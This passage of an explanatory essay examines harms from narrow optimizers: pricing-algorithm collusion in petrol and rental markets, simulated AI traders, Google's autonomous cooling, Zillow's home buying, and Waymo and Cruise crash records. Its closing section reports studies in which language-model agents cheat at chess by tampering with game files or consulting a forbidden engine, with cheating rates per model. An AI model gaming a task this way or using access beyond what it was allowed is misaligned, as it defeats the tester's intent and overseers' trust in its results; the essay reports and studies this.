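At a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40 percent rise would add 3.2 cents, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28 percent rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, so the exact size of the rise is less certain than the pattern.

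If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station with no competitor should benefit too. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. We would expect this if quick retaliation made price cuts pointless.

When a station adopted a pricing algorithm but its neighbour did not, margins in their market did not rise. The algorithm had the same narrow task, direct channel and proxy objective as when both stations adopted one, so these can't explain the difference in margins. The two cases differ in who reacts to the station's prices, which makes this some of the best field evidence that harm depends on other parties' reactions.

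Clark and Ershov say there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms. Nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms the stations use, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, one supplier could be coordinating prices for several competitors without any program needing to learn about its rivals by trial and error.

### RealPage: one model fed with competitors' data

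Prosecutors accused the American company RealPage of that kind of coordination in the rental market. Its software recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says it used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewals and expected vacancies. The case is not evidence that independent programs learn to collude, because RealPage's clients gave private information to a common supplier and received recommendations based on it. In Calvano's experiment, each program learned separately and saw only its rival's past prices.

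The government also alleged that RealPage built in rules called "guardrails", which overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Unlike the safeguards discussed earlier, these rules protected the landlords' prices rather than the renters.

Landlords could reject the recommendations. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, reviewed them every day, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on that company. But a landlord has little reason to reject a rent for being too high if tenants will pay it. As with the molecule generator, human approval gives no protection when the person approving benefits from the harmful output.

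RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and do not come from active leases. RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

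RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing. Its lawyer told The Independent that the company's use of such data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (*DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*). North Carolina's separate case was still active after the judge approved the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

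In October 2026 another judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers. International Business Times' *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that the payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the market. On a rent of $1,500 a month, that is $30 to $195. The companies deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The overcharges are estimates made to divide up a settlement, so they are weaker evidence than the German margins.

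### Learning traders in simulated markets

Trading programs interact far more often than shops change their prices, so slow learning is less of an obstacle for them. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could happen in days or even hours, though they did not model a financial market.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a model in which speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. A speculator who buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals that information, so trading cautiously is more profitable. Competition normally weakens this caution, because a speculator who holds back leaves the profit to others. When Dou and colleagues replaced the model's speculators with reinforcement-learning programs, the programs traded less aggressively than competitors should and kept profits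 above the competitive level.

The researchers found two routes to this result. In one, the programs trade cautiously while prices look normal and aggressively when a price suggests that another has stopped being cautious. In the other, which involves no threat, a program may try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and then avoid such trades, even though they would be profitable on average. If every program makes this mistake, they all profit. Other investors lose, because prices then reflect less of what the speculators know.

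Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behaviour that involves no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about ordinary usage, since to most people collusion means a secret deal, but it does not change the simulated profits or the losses to other traders.

A newer study by Dou and Goldstein shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). As an invented example, suppose speculators buy a $10 share until its price reaches $10.50. Trend-followers notice the rise and push the price to $11.50, the speculators sell to them, and the price drops back to $10. The speculators must overpay at first to profit later, much as a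 feed ranker with a long horizon might give up clicks now to change its users.

Both studies are about simulated markets, and neither shows that real trading programs have learned to do this. The 2010 flash crash did show that traders' automatic reactions to one another can move real prices a long way.

### Whether a high price is an extreme outcome

High prices harm customers, but a *harmful extremity* must also be far outside what the people affected would have accepted. A driver who pays €1.60 more for a tank of petrol is worse off, though probably not by enough to meet that definition.

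The objective limits how high prices go. In Calvano's market, if both firms charged $3, each would sell to only about 18 of the 1,000 customers and earn $35, so a stronger optimizer would stop near $1.92. Russell's account predicts that a program will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme, but here customers can refuse to buy, which reduces the profit the program is built to maximize.

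This limit is weak where customers cannot easily refuse. A family facing the highest estimated overcharge on a $1,500 monthly rent would pay $2,340 more a year, and some families would have to move. For a medicine that patients need to stay alive, the most profitable price could be extreme.

The bad-proxy explanation does not fit these cases well. Facebook's angry-reaction weight was a mistake by the company's own standards, and the company could correct it without making users less active. A pricing program that raises profit by keeping prices high has done what its owner wanted, so the owner has no such reason to change it. If profit counted as a bad proxy because it doesn't measure the welfare of everyone affected, almost any business objective would count as one too.

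The safeguards that stop trading accidents would not help much either. A circuit breaker reacts to sudden price movements, so a petrol price that stays three cents too high for years never triggers one. Competition law, the natural check, mostly targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov write that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if its customers end up paying cartel prices.

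## Google's data-centre cooling and Zillow's home buying: two models moved from advice to action

Most petrol stations with pricing software let it set prices by itself, so comparing them cannot show how much it matters whether software acts directly or only advises. A better test would follow one model from giving advice to acting on its own. Google's data-centre cooling system and the house-price estimate of Zillow, an American property website, both come close to this.

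### Google's model as an adviser

The servers in a data centre turn the electricity they use into heat. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry the heat away, and operators choose settings such as water temperatures and pump speeds. The best combination is hard to find because the machines affect one another and the weather keeps changing.

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe a set of neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted a standard measure called power usage effectiveness:

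PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling and other overheads used no energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the system from recommending settings that would break the operating limits.

In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent and the total overhead by 15 percent. Cooling must have been about 37.5 percent of the overhead, since 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. If the servers use 100 units of energy and the overhead is 12, cooling takes 4.5 units and the system saves 1.8 of them, which lowers the PUE from 1.12 to about 1.10. The building's total energy use falls by only 1.6 percent, but at Google's scale that is a lot of electricity.

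At this stage, managers decided whether to follow each recommendation (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

### Direct control, with two layers of checks

The operators learned some useful practices from the system, but told its developers that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without the work. Ngo expected this kind of pressure for efficiency to take people out of the loop, and in this case it came from the operators themselves.

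*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced Google's advisory model and controls the cooling directly.

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards settings whose effects it is unsure about and settings that would break the operators' safety limits.
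4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. A separate control system at the data centre checks the settings against its own limits before applying them.

Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and hand-written rules then take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually so that the equipment isn't changed suddenly.

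When direct control began, cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 percent. This is less than the 40 percent from the advice stage, but the two figures use different measures and baselines, so they are not evidence that people did better than the direct system. Google had also restricted the direct system to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result.

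Another Google system controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) report that it learned to do this safely within a few hours. They give "the potential for expensive failures" as one reason reinforcement learning is hard to use on real equipment.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google then tried a similar method outside Google, with the building-equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's usual rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling.

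| Stage | Who applied the settings | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 test | Operators | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, start of direct control | The system | 12% |
| Google, nine months later | The system | About 30% |
| University campus | The system | 9% |
| Mixed-use complex | The system | 13% |

The program used ten neural networks and treated the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It added this spread to each prediction before judging a setting. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F for a setting with a spread of 0.8, the total is 45.3 and the program rejects it. Suppose two other settings pass. One has a predicted power use of 300 kilowatts with a spread of 8, and the other 290 with a spread of 30. The program normally picks the first, because 308 is less than 320. (About 5 percent of the time it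 tries a promising setting that it is less sure about, in order to learn.)

Without such a penalty, the program, which compared 100,000 settings, would tend to choose one whose energy use it had underestimated. The more settings it compared, the more likely it would be to find a large underestimate.

Early versions of the model predicted energy use only from the weather and the demand for cooling. The old controller had hardly varied many of the cooling system's settings, so a network could predict energy use well without accounting for their effects. This might not have mattered in a forecast, but it made the network useless for choosing between settings. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing its response with what engineers expected. They also stopped training on the old controller's data, although they had about ten times as much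 of it as of the data they kept.

The program had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but keeping the readings within theirs depended on its predictions. Both the program and Trane's controller sometimes broke the sensor limits, at comparable rates. If the program broke one by too much, or found no settings that satisfied all the limits, Trane's controller took over until a person switched the program back on.

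These limits work only if the sensors are accurate. At one site, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, so the program learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water that the main thermometer measured at 45°F. This saved energy and met the limit. But if the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have sent water that was too warm into the building without breaking any measured limit.

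Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report damage to equipment or harm to anyone, but both groups are describing their own employers' systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the commercial trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. That doubt is about how the system learned, not whether it acted directly.

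Google's record is evidence against the claim that giving a narrow optimizer direct control usually leads to harm. It is weaker evidence that it makes no difference whether the system gives advice or acts directly, because Google added checks and narrowed the permitted settings when it gave the system control.

### Zillow's estimate as information

Zillow launched the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's current value, in 2006. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its median error was 2.65 percent for homes on the market and 7.26 percent for other homes. For $400,000 houses, this means half the estimates would be off by more than about $10,600 if the houses were on the market, and by more than about $29,000 if they were not.

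For years, these errors cost Zillow almost nothing. An owner who saw an estimate of $430,000 for a $400,000 house might be disappointed later, but the sale price depended on what a buyer would pay.

In 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. At first a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change before then. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some markets. These details are investors' allegations in a lawsuit, as set out in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a decision of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington.

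### How unbiased estimates lose money

An owner often knows things about a house that aren't in a model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. Mind Matters (2021) blames Zillow's losses on its algorithms lacking information that owners and estate agents had. Even if a model's errors average zero across all houses, they won't across the houses the company buys, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high.

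Suppose 100 owners each have a house worth $400,000 and know its value. The model's estimate is 5 percent too high for half of the houses and 5 percent too low for the rest. The company offers each owner the model's estimate, and owners accept any offer of at least $400,000.

| Company's policy | Lower offer | Higher offer | Houses bought | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the estimate | $380,000 | $420,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
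| Cut every offer by $20,000 | $360,000 | $400,000 | 50 | $0 | $0 |
| Raise every offer by $20,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |

In the first row, the average error across all 100 houses is zero, but the company overpays by 5 percent on every house it buys. It would have made money on the 50 houses it underestimated, but their owners turned down its offers. Economists call this kind of problem *adverse selection*.

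The loss grows with the size of the errors. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and owners accept only offers that are too high, the average overpayment is about 1.18 times the median error. A median error of 7.26 percent therefore means overpaying by 8.6 percent on average, or about $34,000 on a $400,000 house. A median error of 2.65 percent means overpaying by 3.1 percent, or about $12,500.

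Those figures are too pessimistic for a real company. Owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and many will take less for a quick and certain sale. If every owner in the example accepted $20,000 less, all 100 would sell and the gains would cancel the losses. Inspections and fees also help the buyer. A home-buying company can make money if sellers will pay enough for convenience to outweigh its pricing errors.

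### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

Zillow also had to predict the market. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, according to Fortune (2021). An error in that forecast affects every house at once, so buying more houses doesn't average it out.

Such errors also change how many houses the company buys. If all the estimates in the example were 6 percent lower, owners would reject every offer and the company would lose only the chance of a profit. If they were 5 percent higher, every owner would sell, as in the last row of the table. The company therefore buys the most houses, and its purchasing figures look best, when its estimates are furthest too high.

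Zillow's results changed in a similar way. On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow said it had aimed to stay within 2 percent of breaking even on each home. It made 5.76 percent in the second quarter and expected to lose 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than the company had thought possible.

Adverse selection alone cannot explain that reversal, because owners could choose which offers to accept in both quarters. Rapidly rising prices probably hid the cost of overpaying in the spring, and it became visible when the forecasts turned out too high. Nobody has published how much each problem contributed.

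### Managers raised the offers

People at Zillow made the problem worse. The company was behind its rivals and had a target of 5,000 homes a month. According to the investors' complaint, managers therefore began "Project Ketchup", which aimed to catch up by offering more than both the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts recommended. The 2022 court order gives average increases of 4 to 8 percent between about June and August 2021. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) describes increases of up to 7 percent and reports that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

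These are still allegations, and a trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. But Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, confirmed that the company had decided to buy faster, The Real Deal's *Hubris vs. machines vs. humans* (2021) reports. In Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021), an employee in southern California said Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 percent, and that "no one pumped the brakes." Barton gave a much lower figure, about 10 percent of serious sellers since the service began. The two figures probably cover different periods and places, and may count requests differently.

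In the table, raising every offer by $20,000 doubles both the number of houses bought and the total loss, so the loss per house stays the same. A manager who tracked only the number of purchases would think the policy had worked.

The investors also say Zillow tried to recover the extra cost by giving contractors less work per house at lower rates. Many contractors then turned down jobs, so houses waited longer for renovation and Zillow paid to hold them while the market changed. When Zillow paused buying in October, it also cited a backlog, but blamed it on shortages of labour and supplies.

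The number of homes bought became a poor proxy for business success once Zillow was overpaying. Management targeted this number, but no model was built to maximize it. Better estimates would have reduced Zillow's losses, but managers could still have added several percent to each offer.

### The write-down and the closure

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. On November 2, Zillow (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. That was roughly 2,000 jobs based on The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2021) figure of 8,000 employees, or 1,600 by Michigan Public's lower count.

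Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reports final write-downs of $405 million for the second half of 2021, about $160 million less than the company had forecast, because homes sold for more than expected. The division that bought homes still lost $881 million before tax that year. Zillow lost an average of $24,738 on each home sold in the fourth quarter, after renovation, holding and selling costs but before interest.

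This seriously harmed the people who lost their jobs. Shareholders lost money too, but the company survived with over $3 billion in cash and investments, and homeowners gained when Zillow overpaid them. The write-downs alone were close in size to Knight Capital's loss, but they built up over months instead of 45 minutes, so speed cannot explain why Zillow failed to stop sooner.

### How far only the channel changed

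Both companies made other changes when they moved their models from advice to action. Google tightened its safeguards. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for after a renovation and several months on the market, which is harder than estimating its value today. Zillow also never gave the model full control, because managers could change the offers and owners could refuse them.

The owners' decision whether to sell is an unusual form of human approval. Owners could protect themselves by rejecting low offers, but this removed the purchases that would have been profitable for Zillow and left it with the expensive ones.

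A cooling system has no interests of its own, so it can't exploit a mistaken setting the way a home seller can accept an offer that is too high. The program's search can still favour mistaken predictions, as adverse selection favours mistaken offers. Engineers can reduce that problem by penalizing uncertainty, and the cooling equipment won't change its behaviour to get around the penalty.

Cooling mistakes are also quicker to detect and easier to undo. A system that acts every five minutes gets 288 sets of readings a day and can correct a bad setting at the next step. Zillow had to wait months to learn whether a price was right, and by then it had bought thousands more houses. Undoing a purchase meant finding a buyer and paying the costs of a second sale. Even in the commercial cooling trials, engineers used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not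 switch on and off more than once in two hours and the model looked only 15 minutes ahead.

Some of Google's methods would have suited a home-buying company. Orchard, a rival property company, used automatic valuation for about 70 percent of its process and brought in people when there were too few comparable homes. Its chief executive told The Real Deal that the system needed to distinguish confident estimates from uncertain ones. Declining to bid on homes with uncertain estimates would reduce adverse selection, but it would not help if the forecast for the whole market was wrong. To guard against that, Zillow needed a limit on how many unsold homes it could hold. The limit would have stopped purchases whether the model or managers had set the high offers.

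## Waymo's driverless cars: a direct channel with a low injury rate

A driverless car's mistake can kill someone, whereas a cooling system's usually wastes electricity. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its software steers cars weighing about two tonnes among pedestrians, without a person approving each turn of the wheel. If a direct channel were enough to cause serious harm, we would expect Waymo's cars to injure many people.

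### How a driverless car chooses its path

Designs vary, but in outline a driverless car repeats the same loop many times a second.

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and software identifies the cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. A model predicts where each of them will go over the next few seconds.
3. The planner generates many candidate paths, each with its own steering and speed.
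4. It scores every path on progress, comfort, traffic law and the risk of a collision.
5. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second, then starts again with new sensor readings.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that could be hiding a pedestrian, and its planner minimizes

cost = seconds of delay + discomfort + 10,000 × chance of a collision

| Path | Delay | Discomfort | Chance of a collision | Cost |
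|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Slow to 15 mph | 2 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Stop and wait | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

With these invented numbers, the planner slows down. The collision term works like the danger penalty for the delivery van in the first section, but only if the predictions are right. If the model wrongly predicts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision at 25 mph, the penalty for that path is only 0.1 and the car doesn't slow down.

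Builders therefore add checks that don't depend on the planner's score. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes one used by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, whose cars braked for any object in the road ahead, even if the software could not identify it. Waymo tests each new version of its software against set criteria before release, and its cars can contact a remote worker for help with a confusing scene.

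### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The researchers built this benchmark from police crash records and mileage for the areas where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. About 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they raised the injury benchmark to account for this but did not adjust the others.

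| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

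The cars avoided some kinds of crash much better than others. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. Rear-end crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88, probably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Many described trivial bumps, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 involving Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles.

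That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). The researchers judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Even against their lower benchmark, Waymo had about 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though it had only five in all. Waymo's advantage is large under both methods, but its size depends on which is used.

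### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result and supplies the mileage for both studies. But the law requires the crash reports, and anyone can check Waymo's counts against the public versions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it does not depend on mileage, and its results are consistent with those of the two studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study, in which Waymo also took part, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. That study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

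Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. Its main cities get very little snow, and almost half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas removes part of this advantage. But neither study adjusts for the time of day, and neither can show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

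Many of the cars are empty, so there are fewer people inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell about as much as injuries did. So empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe". The insurance study partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features, and it still found 90 percent fewer injury claims. That comparison doesn't exclude drunk drivers, so it doesn't measure how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

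Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were involved in three, they might be twice as safe, or the difference could easily be luck.

Some people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. The news report *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo car started the crash.

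### School buses, floods and errors shared by the whole fleet

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to software released on August 20, which Waymo replaced on November 5. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, which meant updating their software.

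The violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The car would have done better without the worker's help, although five other vehicles also passed the bus.

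In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

The fleet had other trouble with unusual situations. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). In April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous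 fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026).

If 40 human drivers reach a flooded road, a few may drive in, but 40 cars with the same software are likely to make the same choice. A low average crash rate gives little warning of a shared error, because the fleet may drive millions of miles before it meets the conditions that trigger it. Shared software also makes errors easier to contain. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted the whole fleet's driving in bad weather, which nobody could do with 3,791 human drivers.

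### Cruise's crash in October 2023

Cruise's cars had the same task and direct channel as Waymo's. On the night of October 2, 2023, one was crossing an intersection in San Francisco when a pedestrian walked across its lane against the signal. The car's model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating and gained 8 mph while she was still in front of it. The parked van example describes the same kind of error, where a confident prediction makes the collision penalty almost irrelevant.

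She cleared the lane but stopped in the next one, where a human driver hit her and threw her back towards the Cruise car.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The other driver hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and braking now would avoid her |
| 0.41 seconds before | The collision checker predicts a crash |
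| 0.25 seconds before | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road for safety. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet.

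She survived with severe injuries, which a safety routine partly caused. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a person before moving.

A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the aftermath was very different from Cruise's case. The girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. It then stayed where it was while a remote worker called the emergency services, a call that a bystander made in Cruise's case. The car moved to the kerb only when told to.

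*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim, based on its own model, that an attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in such places.

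These two crashes suggest that what a car does after an impact can matter as much as how fast it brakes. They do not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous on average, and Cruise never published enough mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate.

### Visible injuries, liability and gradual permission

People notice a car crash immediately. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened, and the agency opened an investigation within a week. By contrast, economists had to infer which German petrol stations were using pricing software, and much of the evidence about Facebook's ranking formula came from leaked documents.

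Waymo also pays when its cars injure people. It owns the cars and runs their software, so an injured person has one obvious company to claim against. Injuries therefore reduce Waymo's profits, whereas angry comments raised the measure Facebook was trying to increase and high fuel prices raised the stations' margins. Waymo has less financial incentive to prevent violations in which a car doesn't hit anyone. None of the school-bus violations reported by January 2026 involved a collision, which may be one reason Waymo took so long to fix the problem.

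Waymo expanded gradually too. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and between those years the company added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. California requires one permit to drive without a safety driver and another to charge for rides. Where the cars may drive can also be restricted again, as when Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 because of the construction-zone problem.

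Cruise faced the same visible harm, liability and permits, which didn't prevent its crash but did limit what came next. Cruise made this harder by leaving the dragging out of its early reports to regulators. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman thinks the concealment, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

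## Language-model agents told to win at chess or run a shop

A *language-model agent* is a program trained on a huge amount of text and connected to tools, so that a computer carries out the commands it writes. Its goal can be as narrow as winning a game of chess, but its task is not narrow in the sense used so far. It could make a chess move, edit a file or write an email, whereas Waymo's planner chooses only how to steer and how fast to go.

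### Chess agents that can reach other programs

In 2025 the AI safety organization Palisade Research let language models enter chess moves through a command line. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to tamper with the game, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when prompted.

Newer models still cheat, but how often they do depends heavily on the instructions. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a test in which an agent plays against the chess program Stockfish on a computer that also gives the agent access to a chess engine. Asking that engine for a move counts as cheating. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and then changed one sentence of the instructions. They first told the agent that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, and then that it measured chess ability "with other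 players".

| Agent | Cheated, original sentence | Cheated, new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 30% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra went from cheating in 18 of 20 games to cheating in 3 of 20. Phan and colleagues point out that no agent can beat a top engine by its own play, so the original sentence leaves it unclear what the tester wants. That ambiguity is a much weaker excuse for the 3 games in which the agent still cheated.

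Their own benchmark uses 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions that the agent can win. It describes the opponent as another AI agent, but the opponent is Stockfish in chess and KataGo in Go. The agent can make moves, use files and send requests to other programs, but it cannot run shell commands or browse the web. One of the opponent's files gives the address of an engine that ranks moves. The agent is allowed to read that file, but trying to get help from the engine or alter the game's files counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

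| Agent | Games with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
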